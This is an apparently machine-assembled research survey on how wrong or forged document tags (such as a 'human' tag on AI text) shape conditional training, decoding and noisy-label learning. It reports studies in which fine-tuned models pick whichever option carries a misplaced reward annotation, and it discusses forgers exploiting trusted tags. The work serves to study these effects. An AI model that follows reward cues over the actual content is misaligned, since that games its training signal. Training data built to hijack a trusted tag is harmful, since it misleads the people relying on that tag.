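At a flip rate of zero, the tag's weight is infinite. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) works through a similar case, in which a source states that a coin lands heads with probability 0.9. An observer who thinks the source is right with probability 0.8, and otherwise uninformative, starts with an estimate of 0.82 and revises it as the coin is tossed. An observer who takes the source to be perfectly reliable stays at 0.9 even after a hundred tails.

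When a document is tagged "human" and some human might have written the text so far, the ideal learner continues it as that human would. But at a difference of 0.05 nats per token, a typical AI text of 1,000 tokens is about 5 × 10²¹ times less probable as human writing. No corpus with perfect tags will contain such a text under the "human" tag. The training loss counts only documents that occur, so it doesn't depend on what the model does with this combination. How the model handles the conflict between tag and text therefore depends on the network's own tendencies.

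In *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, Jia and Wu (2026) fine-tuned three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on CommonsenseQA questions, with "(Reward: 5)" beside the correct option and "(Reward: 0)" beside the others. Answering the question and following the annotation therefore gave the same result on every training item. When Jia and Wu moved the high reward to a wrong option, the models chose that option on 97–100% of items, compared with 12–16% for models trained on the same questions without annotations. When the questions had no annotations, the annotation-trained models still answered 72–78% correctly on average, so they had learned to answer questions as well as to follow annotations.

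Jia and Wu suggest that following the annotation may be the easier rule to learn, although they did not measure this. A single training item with the annotation in the wrong place would have been enough for an ideal learner to reject that rule, because only answering the question would then have fitted every item. Their annotations mark answers rather than documents, but if a document tag is never wrong, a learner likewise can't tell from the training data whether to rely on the tag or the document's content.

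A few wrong tags therefore determine how much weight an ideal learner gives the tag, whereas perfect tags leave that weight open and so permit a model in which the tag always overrides the text. With flip rates of 1%, the weight is 4.6 nats, and stronger evidence from the text outweighs it. This is a problem for a developer who wants a "human" tag to hold even when the text seems too good for a human author, which is the use Hubinger and colleagues have in mind.

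### Sampling and the minority share

How often a user sees text from the wrong class also depends on how the program picks tokens. Most programs have a temperature setting τ. They raise each candidate token's probability to the power 1/τ and rescale the results so that they sum to one. Setting τ to 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. As τ approaches zero, the chance of picking the most probable token approaches one. Always picking that token is called greedy decoding.

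At temperature 1, the ideal learner reproduces the wrongly tagged documents at their true rate. With a contamination share of 1%, about ten in 1,000 sampled documents come from the wrong group. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove more generally that a model that has learned the average of several sources performs at their average level, so it cannot beat the best of them.

Lowering the temperature makes the most likely token even more likely. If one token has 99% of the probability and another has 1%, a temperature of 0.5 reduces the second to about one in 10,000, and greedy decoding never picks it. Zhang and colleagues compared this to a vote among the sources and tested it by training 50-million-parameter models on chess games between players rated up to a fixed ceiling. With a ceiling of 1000, the model played at a rating of about 1500 at a temperature of 0.001,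 presumably because weak players make different mistakes but often find the same good moves. With a ceiling of 1500, where the games were less varied, the model did not surpass its players.

The vote can work even when most of the data is wrong. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 on invented facts written by simulated experts. Each expert was right about only 20% of the facts and gave random wrong answers for the rest. At temperature 1, a model's accuracy stayed close to that of its experts. With greedy decoding and 100 experts, it exceeded 80%, because the experts' errors were scattered and the correct answer was usually the most common one.

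The same arithmetic can favour wrongly tagged documents. Suppose 99% of the documents under a tag deserve it, and these open in 200 equally common ways, so each opening has a probability of 0.495%. If the other 1% all begin with the same boilerplate, that boilerplate is the most probable opening, and greedy decoding picks it every time. Wrongly tagged pages are more likely to share an opening if they come from one content farm or one forger than if a detector misjudged them one by one.

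The problem is far worse for methods that search for the most probable complete text. In *MAP's not dead yet* (2023), Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel imagine data in which a small share of the outputs comes from a pool of ten bad texts. If a sentence has 20 good translations, a good one remains the most probable output until a third of the data is bad. If a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ possible good abstracts, the bad share only has to exceed 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰ for a bad abstract to become the most probable. If one in a trillion abstracts were bad, ordinary sampling would almost never produce a bad one, but the most probable abstract would be bad.

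Picking tokens one at a time avoids part of this problem. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that lowering the temperature for each token differs from favouring probable whole texts. For example, suppose 40% of the documents under a tag are copies of one two-word text, and the other 60% share a different first word but split evenly between two second words. Greedy decoding picks the more common first word and ends with a text of probability 30%, while a search over whole texts returns the copied one, at 40%.

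Machine translation provides a real case of wrong labels, where some training pairs contain the source sentence twice instead of a translation. Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, found that 1.1–2.0% of the pairs in two standard datasets were such copies. Their English–French model gave the first word of a copy about the probability expected from the noise rate, but after three copied words it was almost certain to copy the rest. Greedy decoding produced copies for 2.6% of sentences, which is above the rate in the data. Beam search, which keeps several partial translations and extends the most probable ones, produced copies for 3.5% of sentences when it kept 20 partial translations.

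Beam search exaggerates copies further when the training data contains more of them. *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation* (2021) reports that with about 10% copies in the training data, beam search copied around half of the sentences. Sampling many translations and choosing the one most similar to the others kept copies below 10%. Sentences with many good translations are the most likely to be copied. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) points out that with 1% copies, the copy becomes the most probable output once a sentence has more than about 100 equally good translations.

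Low temperature also stops helping once the prompt looks enough like AI text to outweigh the tag. In the example with a 0.1% flip rate, AI text is the minority at the start of a document. The odds are even after 138 tokens of AI-like prompt, and beyond that point human text is the minority. Greedy decoding then suppresses the human continuation that the tag was meant to produce. Low temperature therefore protects reasonably well against scattered errors when the prompt is short or neutral, but poorly when the prompt resembles the wrong class.

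### Where real models may depart from the ideal

These predictions assume that the model fits its data perfectly. Experiments on artificial languages show that a model can seem to do so when it does not. For *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025), Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues trained small models on text they generated from 32 grammars. In some runs, half of the documents carried accurate tags that described their grammar wholly or in part. When tested without tags, all the models had practically the same loss and were about equally well calibrated. But with prompts of only five tokens, the model trained without tags produced grammatical completions 81% of the time, and the one trained with full tags never did. With prompts of 25 tokens, the two did about equally well.

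The models trained with tags had not learned to infer the grammar from a few tokens, because the tag usually supplied it. Higuchi and colleagues did not test false tags, so applying this result to them is an extrapolation. If a model is poor at inferring the grammar from a short text, it should give that text less weight against the tag than Bayes' rule prescribes, and it would need more text to override a wrong tag.

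Results from DEMix Layers support the same conclusion. Gururangan and colleagues also tested an ordinary model with a token for the source in front of each block of 1,024 tokens. In the smallest model, the token cut perplexity from 19.9 to 19.2, which lowers the total loss by more than 30 nats per block. A choice among eight sources carries at most ln 8, or 2.1 nats, of information. An ideal learner could lower its loss by no more than that, since it would soon recognise the source from the text. The next larger model did slightly worse with the token, so chance differences between training runs may explain part of the smallest model's improvement.

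The assumption that each token adds its full weight is doubtful too. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 examples of yes-or-no answers in the character of, for instance, a psychopath, and measured the probability that the model would answer the same way. They also shifted the model's internal activations in a fixed direction, which acted like a constant added to the log odds, much as a tag would. A formula that added the two kinds of evidence predicted held-out probabilities with a correlation of 0.98. But the evidence from the examples grew more slowly than their number, in proportion to N^(1−α) for N examples.

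This changes how much text a tag can withstand. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026), which fits a similar formula to models that learn the structure of a graph from their prompt, gives the tipping point as

N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α))

where b is the initial log odds, negative when they are unfavourable, and γ is the strength of the evidence. If α is 0, a tag with a 0.1% flip rate withstands about three times as much contrary text as one with a 10% flip rate. If α were 0.5, it would withstand about ten times as much. The token counts in the table may therefore be too low for real models, and too low by the most for the most reliable tags.

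The predictions also assume that prompts resemble the training data, and many do not. The same problem arises in chess, where the theorems of Zhang and colleagues require every position to occur in training, but almost every position is new after about 15 moves. Their models still played well, apparently because they represented similar positions in similar ways. A language model may likewise treat a new prompt like similar text from training, in which case the mixture formula is a fair guide. When nothing in training is similar, as with the "human" tag on a paper dated 2040, the formula makes no prediction.

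The last assumption, which Na and colleagues make explicitly, is that errors do not depend on a document's content once its class is known. If it fails, the mixture formula and its bound still hold, because q describes whichever documents carry the tag wrongly, but the tag's weight varies with content. The detector from the earlier example misses half of the AI-written pages in Danish and none in other languages. Its average flip rate of 1% would suggest a weight of about 4.6 nats. In Danish, the weight is only ln 2, or 0.7 nats, and 14 tokens of contrary text cancel it. In other languages, no amount of contrary text would cancel the tag, because the detector makes no such errors there.

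Tags that a classifier derives from the text break the assumption in another way. The detector's output depends only on the words, so for an ideal learner that has the whole document, the tag adds no evidence about who wrote it. Adding the tag's weight to the text's weight would count the same evidence twice. Partway through a document, the tag gives information about how the rest will score with the detector. Conditioning on the "human" tag therefore favours text that the detector would label human, including AI text that it cannot recognise. A web address recorded by the crawler comes from outside the text, so adding the two weights works better for it.

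## What research on noisy labels shows, and how much carries over

Most research on wrong labels concerns classifiers, which take in an item such as a photograph and predict its label. Classifiers tolerate a surprisingly large share of wrong labels. In conditional training, however, the tag is the input and the document is the output, so the closest comparison is with image generators, which take a label and produce a picture. Wrong labels damage image generators much more directly than they damage classifiers.

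### Classifiers trained on flipped labels

The basic result comes from Angluin and Laird's *Learning from Noisy Examples* (1988). Suppose that every item belongs to one of two classes and that chance flips each label with probability ε, whatever the item looks like. Consider a rule that misclassifies a share e of the items. It disagrees with the noisy label if the rule is wrong and the label right, or if the rule is right and the label flipped:

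disagreement = e(1 − ε) + (1 − e)ε = ε + (1 − 2ε)e

A perfect rule disagrees with a share ε of the labels, and any worse rule disagrees with more as long as ε is below one half. A learner can therefore find the best rule by counting disagreements, even though many of the labels are wrong. The noise makes the rules harder to tell apart, because it shrinks every difference between them by a factor of 1 − 2ε. Detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many examples, so the cost of the noise is a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε)². For a finite set of N candidate rules, Angluin and Laird proved that

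m = 2 ln(2N/δ) / [e²(1 − 2ε)²]

examples are enough to find a rule with an error of at most e, with probability 1 − δ, where ε is an upper bound on the flip rate. The factor is only 1.04 at a flip rate of 1% and 1.6 at 10%. It reaches 25 at 40% and 2,500 at 49%.

Neural networks minimise a loss instead of counting disagreements. In *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues showed how to correct the loss for flips. If both classes have a flip rate of ε, the corrected loss for an item with the observed label y is

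corrected loss(y) = [(1 − ε) · loss(y) − ε · loss(other label)] / (1 − 2ε)

The average of this expression over the random flips equals the loss on the true label, so anyone who knows ε can train a model on noisy labels as if they were clean. Dividing by 1 − 2ε magnifies chance differences between examples, so this method also needs more data as ε approaches one half.

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues tested neural networks on far heavier noise in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017). They kept the correctly labelled examples and diluted them with randomly labelled ones. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, networks recognised more than 90% of new digits even when the training data held 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one. The networks also tolerated wrong labels drawn more often from easily confused classes. Heavier dilution required a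 larger dataset.

Some arithmetic helps explain this result. If 100 labels are drawn at random from ten digits, about ten are right by chance. Adding the one correct example makes about 11 of the 101 labels correct, while each wrong digit appears about ten times. That lead of one percentage point is enough for a classifier that picks the most likely class. With K equally common classes and errors spread evenly over the wrong ones, the right label stays the most common until the flip rate reaches (K − 1)/K, which is 90% for ten classes. If all the errors in a class go to the same wrong label, the limit is 50%.

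### Memorised errors and errors that depend on content

Those limits assume unlimited data, and networks trained on ordinary datasets perform well below them. In *Pre-Train To Gain*, Szczecina, Pellegrino and Fieguth (2025) trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs in ten classes. They gave a random share of the photographs a wrong label and tested the classifier on correctly labelled ones. Its accuracy was 83.3% with clean labels, 80.4% at a flip rate of 20%, 73.0% at 40% and 27.3% at 80%. Even at 80%, the right label was more than twice as common as any single wrong one. But only 10,000 correct labels remained, whereas Rolnick and colleagues added noise without removing correct examples.

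Networks can also memorise wrong labels. They tend to learn consistent patterns first and individual exceptions later, so the length of training matters. The results above come from ten passes over the data. When Szczecina and colleagues trained for 100 passes, accuracy peaked and then fell sharply as the classifier fitted the wrong labels. Developers usually train a language model for one or a few passes over most of its data, so it has less opportunity to memorise wrong labels, except on documents that occur in many copies.

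Much of the damage at high flip rates came from learning poor visual features under wrong labels. At a flip rate of 80%, a classifier that first learned features from the same photographs without any labels reached 57.2%, more than double the score of the one trained from scratch. A language model also learns much from the documents regardless of their tags, so wrong tags should mainly affect the connection it learns between tag and text, and do little harm to its grammar or general knowledge.

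Human labeling errors depend on content, because people confuse some pictures more than others. Szczecina and colleagues repeated their test using human labels, about 40% of which were wrong. The classifier scored 72.7%, almost the same as with random errors at that rate. On a version with 100 classes, it did slightly better with human errors (43.9%) than with random ones (41.4%). Content-dependent errors are not always worse for average accuracy than random ones.

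The guarantee for random flips does not hold when errors are concentrated in one kind of item. If a detector labels 60% of AI-written Danish pages "human", the most common label for such pages is wrong. A classifier trained on the detector's output will learn to label them human, and more data with the same errors will increase its confidence in that label.

### When the label is the input

A classifier only has to pick the most likely class, but a generator is given the class and has to produce items like those that carried that label, including the wrongly labelled ones. A classifier trained on the diluted MNIST data recognises more than 90% of digits, but a generator that matched the same data perfectly would draw a seven only 11% of the time when asked for one.

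In experiments, conditional GANs, in which a generator learns to fool a second network, perform close to this prediction or worse. Thekumparampil and colleagues used a separate classifier to measure how often the generated image belonged to the requested class. On MNIST, the share fell from 99.4% with clean labels to 87.3% with 10% of labels flipped, 76.5% with 20% and 57.0% with 40%. An ideal learner would have scored about 90%, 80% and 60%.

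On CIFAR-10, the share fell from 75.1% with clean labels to 50.7% at a flip rate of 20% and 34.0% at 40%. If the generator had learned the mix of correctly and wrongly labelled images as well as it learned the clean data, the shares would have been about 61% and 46%. One possible reason for the extra loss is that the network learns to rely less on labels when they are noisier. Image quality hardly fell. The Inception Score, which is high when a standard classifier recognises each image confidently and the images cover many classes, went from 8.13 to 7.75 at a flip rate of 40%. This score does not measure whether the recognised class is the requested one.

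Some generators resist random errors much better. *Label-Noise Robust Generative Adversarial Networks* (Kaneko, Ushiku and Harada, 2018) compares generators with and without an auxiliary classifier. This classifier learns from the noisy labels, and training rewards the generator for images that the classifier assigns to the requested class. The table gives CIFAR-10 results for one model of each type, though the two also differ in other design details. Replacement labels came from all ten classes, so one in ten was right by chance.

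| Labels replaced at random | Labels still correct | Requested class, no auxiliary classifier | Requested class, with auxiliary classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 81.1% | 94.7% |
| 30% | 73% | 60.2% | 91.7% |
| 50% | 55% | 38.5% | 88.9% |
| 70% | 37% | 23.2% | 86.7% |
| 90% | 19% | 13.1% | 40.9% |

Without the auxiliary classifier, the results track the share of correct labels and stay below it. Kaneko and colleagues tested four designs of this type by training a new classifier on the generated images and measuring its accuracy on real ones. Accuracy fell almost linearly as the noise rate rose, with a correlation of −0.989. With the auxiliary classifier, the generator tolerates wrong labels the way a classifier does, because it is trained to produce whatever class is most common under the label.

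That tolerance depends on the right class being the most common one. In another test, Kaneko and colleagues swapped 70% of the cat and dog labels, so 70% of the images labelled "cat" showed dogs. When asked for a cat, the model without an auxiliary classifier produced cats 35.6% of the time and dogs 55.9%. The model with one produced cats 13.4% of the time and dogs 83.9%. Favouring the most common class removes scattered errors but amplifies a consistent error that affects most of the labels.

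Ordinary conditional training has no auxiliary classifier, so a language model should behave more like the first of these two models. A low sampling temperature can favour the majority in a similar way, but it has the same weakness.

In diffusion models, which have largely replaced GANs as image generators, wrong labels also affect how well images match their labels much more than they affect overall quality. Na and colleagues measured both with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when they are more alike. On CIFAR-10, the FID for all images together rose only from 1.92 with clean labels to 2.00 when 20% of labels were flipped and 2.07 at 40%. The average FID within each class rose from 10.23 to 16.21 and 30.45. Overall quality hardly changes because a dog generated under the label "cat" is still a good picture of a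 dog, and the full set of outputs still contains about the right number of dogs.

Even a measure that takes the label into account can hide errors. One common test is to train a classifier on the generated images and apply it to real ones. On MNIST, this score fell only from 98.6% to 94.3% at a flip rate of 20%, because the classifier learned well despite the wrong images, just as classifiers can learn well despite wrong labels. Density is a more direct measure of how closely generated images lie to real ones of the requested class. It fell to 81% of its clean value at a flip rate of 20% and to 65% at 40%, roughly in proportion to the share of correct labels. Anyone testing a document tag should likewise examine the outputs directly, because a classifier trained on them could score well despite many mistakes.

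When labels contain real errors, developers can choose between a large dataset with those errors and a smaller one with checked labels. Clothing1M contains a million pictures from shopping websites, only about 62% of them correctly labeled. Kaneko and colleagues trained image generators on the whole set and on 50,000 pictures with checked labels. For the design with an auxiliary classifier, the large noisy set gave better overall images, with an FID of 4.4 against 6.8. But a classifier trained on those generated images scored 49.5%, compared with 56.6% for one trained on images from the small-set generator. The design without an auxiliary classifier showed the same pattern. If document tags behave similarly, adding documents with unreliable tags could improve a language model overall while making it harder to steer.

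### When slight corruption improves a generator

In *Slight Corruption in Pre-training Data Makes Better Diffusion Models*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2024) found that a few wrong labels improved models on most measures, contrary to what the earlier results suggest. They trained more than 50 diffusion models, some on ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes) and others on CC3M (images with captions from the web). They corrupted 0%, 2.5%, 5%, 7.5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of the labels or captions by assigning a random class or swapping the captions of two images. They then compared 50,000 images from each model with real ones.

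As corruption rose, almost every measure first improved, at rates up to about 7.5%, and then got worse, though some remained better than in the clean model at higher rates. In one pair of ImageNet models, corrupting 2.5% of the labels improved the FID from 10.12 to 8.98 and the Inception Score from 170.2 to 175.8. Which model scored better varied during the first third of training, but the corrupted model did better on both measures at every later check.

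Models pretrained with slight corruption had equal or better precision, the share of generated images that look realistic, and recall, the share of real images that resemble something the model can produce. Their outputs were more varied, and fewer closely resembled a particular training image. The models trained on captions also scored higher on how well each image matched its prompt. The pattern held for other model designs, for errors confined to a subset of classes, and for captions that GPT-4 had rewritten to introduce mistakes. The models pretrained with slight corruption kept their advantage after further training to follow outlines or region maps.

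Chen and colleagues explain this with a simplified mathematical model. Each class is a bell-shaped cloud of points around its own mean. The generator is linear, and corruption takes the form of random noise of size γ in the numerical vector that represents the label. With correct labels, the generator reproduces the sample mean m and the sample covariance S of the class's training examples. With noisy labels, it produces

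mean = m/(1 + γ²)

covariance = S + [γ²/(1 + γ²)] · ‖m‖² · I

where ‖m‖ is the length of the mean vector and I is the identity matrix. The noise pulls the class slightly towards the origin and spreads it out in every direction. The extra spread increases the variety of the output. It can also bring the output closer to the truth, because a finite sample tends to understate how varied a class is. With n training examples, the sample variance averages (n − 1)/n of the true variance, or 90% with ten examples. A little noise compensates for the shortfall, while too much overshoots.

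The theorem uses the squared Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into another. If γ is at most of the order of 1/√n, noise reduces this distance by at least an amount proportional to γ²d/n, where d is the number of dimensions. At the largest noise level this covers, the guaranteed reduction is proportional to d/n², so it is a million times smaller for a class with a thousand times as many examples. The actual reduction may be larger, since the theorem gives only a lower bound. But the result suggests that noise would help much less for a document tag attached to millions of pages than for an ImageNet class with about 1,300 photographs.

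The theory also leaves out what makes wrong tags a concern. Noise in the label vector blurs a class but never adds examples of another one, whereas a flipped label brings in a complete picture of something else. Chen and colleagues provide evidence that wrong labels aren't the useful ingredient. They compared ways of disturbing the labels of the same ImageNet model:

| Labels during training | FID (lower is better) | Inception Score (higher is better) |
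|---|---|---|
| Correct | 9.44 | 138.5 |
| A fixed set of wrong labels | 8.44 | 140.3 |
| Wrong labels, chosen afresh during training | 8.13 | 143.1 |
| Correct, with dropout | 8.67 | 145.8 |
| Correct, with label smoothing | 8.49 | 146.3 |
| Correct, with slight noise in the label vector | 7.00 | 170.7 |

Dropout randomly disables parts of a network during training, and label smoothing makes the labels less definite. Both are standard ways to stop a network from fitting its training data too closely. Here they improved FID about as much as the fixed wrong labels did, and slight noise in the label vector worked much better. A developer who wanted this benefit for a language model could therefore try these methods with correct tags and would have no reason to tolerate wrong ones.

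### Why the benefit may not extend to steering

A safety tag should be judged mainly by how often the model produces unwanted text when given the tag. Most of the measures that improved for Chen and colleagues do not capture the equivalent for images. FID, precision and recall compare the whole set of outputs with real images, and the Inception Score gives credit for any recognisable class, even if it isn't the one requested. Na and colleagues found that overall FID barely changes even when 40% of the labels are wrong. More variety isn't always desirable either, since AI-written text produced under a "human" tag would add variety that the tag is meant to exclude.

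The match between image and prompt is the result closest to steering, and its improvement deserves some weight. But the score is an average, so it can improve even if a small number of images don't match their prompts at all. If matching images scored 0.30 and unrelated ones 0.15, making 2.5% of the outputs unrelated would lower the average by less than 0.004, and a slight improvement in the other outputs would more than make up for that. A developer worried about rare but harmful text would care more about the 2.5% than about the average.

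The sampling method may have hidden errors too. Chen and colleagues generated their images with guidance, the method that *URLs Help, Topics Guide* borrowed to strengthen the effect of a tag. If guidance worked exactly, it would sample each image x under a label c with probability proportional to

p(x) · [p̃(x | c)/p(x)]^s

where p(x) is the image's probability across the whole dataset, p̃(x | c) is its probability under the label, errors included, and s is the guidance scale. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common classes, and 5% of the images under each label are a random selection from the whole dataset. Images of the right class are then about 950 times as common under the label as they are overall, while images of other classes are only a twentieth as common. At s = 1, which means no guidance, about 5% of the outputs belong to the wrong class. At s = 1.5, the lowest scale at which they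 evaluated the pretrained models directly, this falls to about 0.04%. Real guidance only approximates the formula, but it should suppress random errors strongly.

This may help reconcile the two sets of results on diffusion models. Na and colleagues mainly studied models without guidance, tested flip rates of 20% and up, and measured quality within each class. Chen and colleagues used guidance, found their improvements at 7.5% or less, and mostly measured quality across all classes.

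Guidance offers no such protection against forged tags. If a forger's documents appear only under the trusted tag, they are as strongly associated with it as the documents that should have it, so the formula leaves their share unchanged. The formula can also increase that share. If half of the documents that should have the tag have lost it, but all of the forger's documents carry it, the forger's documents are twice as strongly associated with the tag. At s = 1.5, their odds rise by a factor of √2, which turns a contamination share of 1% into about 1.4%.

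The smallest non-zero noise rate that Chen and colleagues tested was 2.5%, or one example in 40, while a developer concerned about dangerous text may care about a rate of one document in 10,000 or lower. The benefit of slight noise may also depend on how familiar the task is. Earlier work on classifiers, which Chen and colleagues cite, found that slight label noise in pretraining helped on later tasks with similar data but hurt on tasks with unfamiliar data. Asking for a human-written paper from 2040 is closer to a task with unfamiliar data.

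## Experiments on language models with unreliable tags

The experiments on image generators varied the share of wrong labels and measured how often the output belonged to the requested class. Literature searches found no equivalent experiment on language models, which would compare pretraining runs that differ only in how many document tags are wrong. The closest experiments either fine-tune existing models with a cue of varying reliability or pretrain small models with errors in another kind of label. Several measure reliance, the extent to which a model's output follows a cue when the cue conflicts with the text. Reliance can fall steeply while most cues are still correct, whereas the image generators' accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the share of wrong labels.

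### Reliance on a cue that is sometimes wrong

Jia and Wu found that models trained with perfectly reliable reward annotations almost always chose a wrong answer when the high reward was beside it. They also trained models with less reliable annotations. In each training question, they put the high reward beside the correct option with probability p, and otherwise beside a wrong option picked at random. In both cases, they trained the model to give the correct answer. At test time, they put the high reward beside a wrong option in every question and counted how often the model chose that option.

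Jia and Wu trained Qwen3-8B on 1,119 school science questions from ARC-Challenge, with three runs at each of two reliabilities, p = 0.5 and p = 1. The models trained at p = 0.5 chose the marked wrong option 5.3% of the time, and those trained at p = 1 chose it 94.6% of the time. When the test questions had no annotations, the p = 0.5 models answered 91.0% correctly and the p = 1 models answered 86.0% correctly.

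The 5.3% is close to the 3% expected by chance if a model gets 9% of the questions wrong and spreads its mistakes evenly over three wrong options. Yet the annotation at p = 0.5 was informative, since the marked option was correct half the time, compared with about a quarter of the time for an option picked at random. The models mostly ignored the annotation because they could answer the questions without it.

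Testing only two reliabilities doesn't show how reliance changes between them, so Jia and Wu tested three models at many values of p. They used GSM8K, a set of math word problems, which they turned into multiple-choice questions. Reliance rose mostly at high reliabilities. The midpoint of the fitted curves was at a reliability between about 0.86 and 0.94, depending on the model, and the rise from 10% to 90% took an increase in reliability of 0.14 to 0.27. A model that nearly always follows a perfect cue would therefore follow the cue only about half the time if 6% to 14% of the cues in training were wrong.

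These experiments trained adapters, small sets of parameters added to a model whose own parameters stay fixed. Jia and Wu also fine-tuned all the parameters of a fourth model, Olmo-3-7B. It also learned to follow the cue, but only when the cue was more reliable than it had to be with adapters. This single run is weak evidence about where the midpoint would lie in pretraining, which also trains every parameter.

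### Why the curve is not a straight line

Under the mixture formula, each additional wrong tag adds the same amount of wrong-class text to the output, because the model has no other evidence when a user supplies only a tag. In Jia and Wu's test, the question also provides evidence, so the model can solve it, follow the cue, or weigh its own answer against the cue.

An ideal learner would weigh them by Bayes' rule. If a question has K options, the cue stands beside a given option with probability p when that option is correct, and with probability (1 − p)/(K − 1) when a different one is. The cue's evidence for the marked option over any other is therefore

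weight of the cue = ln[p(K − 1)/(1 − p)]

With four options, this is 1.1 nats at a reliability of 0.5, 3.3 at 0.9 and 5.0 at 0.98, and it has no limit at 1. Now suppose that, without the cue, the learner gives the correct answer a probability r and divides the rest equally among the wrong options. Its evidence for the correct answer over the marked wrong one is

weight of the question = ln[r(K − 1)/(1 − r)]

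The two expressions have the same form, so comparing them only requires comparing p with r. However many options there are, a learner that always picks the most probable one follows a misplaced cue when the cue is more reliable than the learner's own answer. If the learner is 95% confident in its answer, it keeps that answer when the cue is right 90% of the time, but follows the cue when the cue is right 98% of the time.

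Confidence varies from question to question, so the share of questions on which the learner follows the cue rises gradually over a range of reliabilities centred on its typical confidence. The GSM8K results roughly fit this account. With p = 0.5, the models answered 81–87% of the questions correctly when no cue was present, slightly below the midpoints of their reliance curves. Gemma had the highest midpoint and also the highest accuracy without a cue at each reliability that Jia and Wu tested with several runs. But they did not test this explanation, and the cause could run the other way, with less reliance on the cue leading a model to learn more arithmetic.

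Which of the two patterns applies to a document tag depends on the prompt. The proportional rule is the better guide after a short, neutral prompt, which gives little evidence of the document's type, while the reliance curve is the better guide after a long prompt that contradicts the tag. Cutting contamination from 10% to 2% lowers the share of wrong-class text after a neutral prompt by at most 8 percentage points, but it could take a model from mostly following a contradictory prompt to mostly following the tag.

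This also means that the exact midpoints, 0.86 to 0.94, don't apply to document tags. A multiple-choice question offers a fixed amount of evidence, while the evidence in a document grows with its length.

### What a perfect cue costs

In the GSM8K runs, the models got worse at solving the problems without the cue as the cue became more reliable, so some unreliability may help. The table gives accuracies averaged over three runs and midpoints that Jia and Wu fitted to the same runs.

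| Model | Midpoint of reliance | Accuracy without cue, trained at p = 0.90 | At p = 0.95 | At p = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.89 | 66.8% | 62.6% | 56.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.94 | 80.8% | 71.2% | 60.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 68.9% | 61.8% | 53.0% |

When models were trained with a perfect cue, their accuracy without it fell to 32–41%. Misplacing just 2% of the cues in training was associated with accuracy at least 12 points higher, presumably because the models could no longer get every training answer right by copying the cue. On CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, the models kept most of their accuracy even after training with a perfect cue. The two experiments used different prompt formats and training settings, and Jia and Wu do not claim to know which difference matters.

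*A POS Tier Is the Key to Automated Annotation* (2026), a small study of interlinear glossing, shows how one model trained only on correct tags handled wrong ones. In interlinear glossing, linguists write the meaning and grammatical role of each word beneath a transcript. The model learned to gloss Irabu, an endangered language of southern Japan, with the correct part of speech supplied for every word. At test time, an automatic tagger supplied the parts of speech and got 34 of 405 wrong. The model scored 0.960 on correctly tagged words, compared with 0.930 for a model that used no tags, but only 0.218 on wrongly tagged words, compared with 0.494 without tags.

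Each correct tag therefore added about 3 points, and each wrong one took away about 28. If those figures held at other error rates, the tags would do more harm than good once more than about 10% of them were wrong. The sample of 34 is small, and the tagger made its mistakes on words that were hard anyway. Still, the effect is in the same direction as in Jia and Wu.

Models that have learned to follow a cue this closely don't readily adjust when it stops being informative. Jia and Wu took models trained with a perfect cue and put the high reward on a random option in each test question. The models still chose the marked option 99–100% of the time, and their accuracy dropped to 22–26%, about how often the reward landed on the correct answer. Telling the models to ignore the annotation barely helped. When the reward was on a wrong option, Qwen3 still chose that option on 97% of questions and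 Gemma on all of them. Jia and Wu tested only one wording of the instruction this way, but a user can't assume that a warning in the prompt will make a model discount an unreliable tag.

Models can also learn to rely strongly on a cue from few examples. In another experiment, Jia and Wu added correct annotations to only part of a training set of 6,000 questions. With 61 questions annotated (about 1%), Qwen3 answered 49.6% of test questions correctly when the cue pointed to a wrong option. With 10% annotated, it answered 10.4% correctly. A model trained without annotations scored 66.8%, though on a different number of test questions. A document tag on a tiny part of a corpus could likewise come to have strong control over the output.

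Some of this reliance may predate the fine-tuning. A Qwen3 model that Jia and Wu fine-tuned only on general instructions, without reward annotations, followed a misplaced reward in 59.7% of its answers. Training on ordinary questions without annotations may suppress this tendency, while training with annotations may preserve or strengthen it. Models trained with the nonsense word "Florp" in place of "Reward" followed that cue just as closely, so reward-related wording was not necessary. But for a tag with an ordinary meaning, such as "human" or "trusted", a fine-tuning experiment measures both the reliance learned in fine-tuning and the model's existing associations with the word.

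### Sources that proved reliable

A tag can also influence what a model learns from a document. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* by fine-tuning Pythia, a 2.8-billion-parameter model, in two stages. They used facts about 4,000 famous people and replaced the names with meaningless aliases, so "xyz" might stand for Cleopatra.

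In the first stage, the model trained on questions and answers about the aliases, such as a question about what xyz did, answered "queen", and on separate definitions stating whom each alias stood for. Every definition began with one of two tags, both random six-character strings. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers, while those with the other never did. For example, a definition might say an alias stood for Socrates when the answers described someone who had lived in the United Kingdom. The model could learn which tag was reliable only by connecting definitions with questions in other training examples.

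The second stage contained only definitions of new aliases, some with the reliable tag and some with the unreliable one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues then asked the model questions about these aliases and scored the answers as if all the new definitions were true. The model answered better about aliases whose definitions had the reliable tag, so it had absorbed more from those definitions, although its training loss was practically the same for both kinds.

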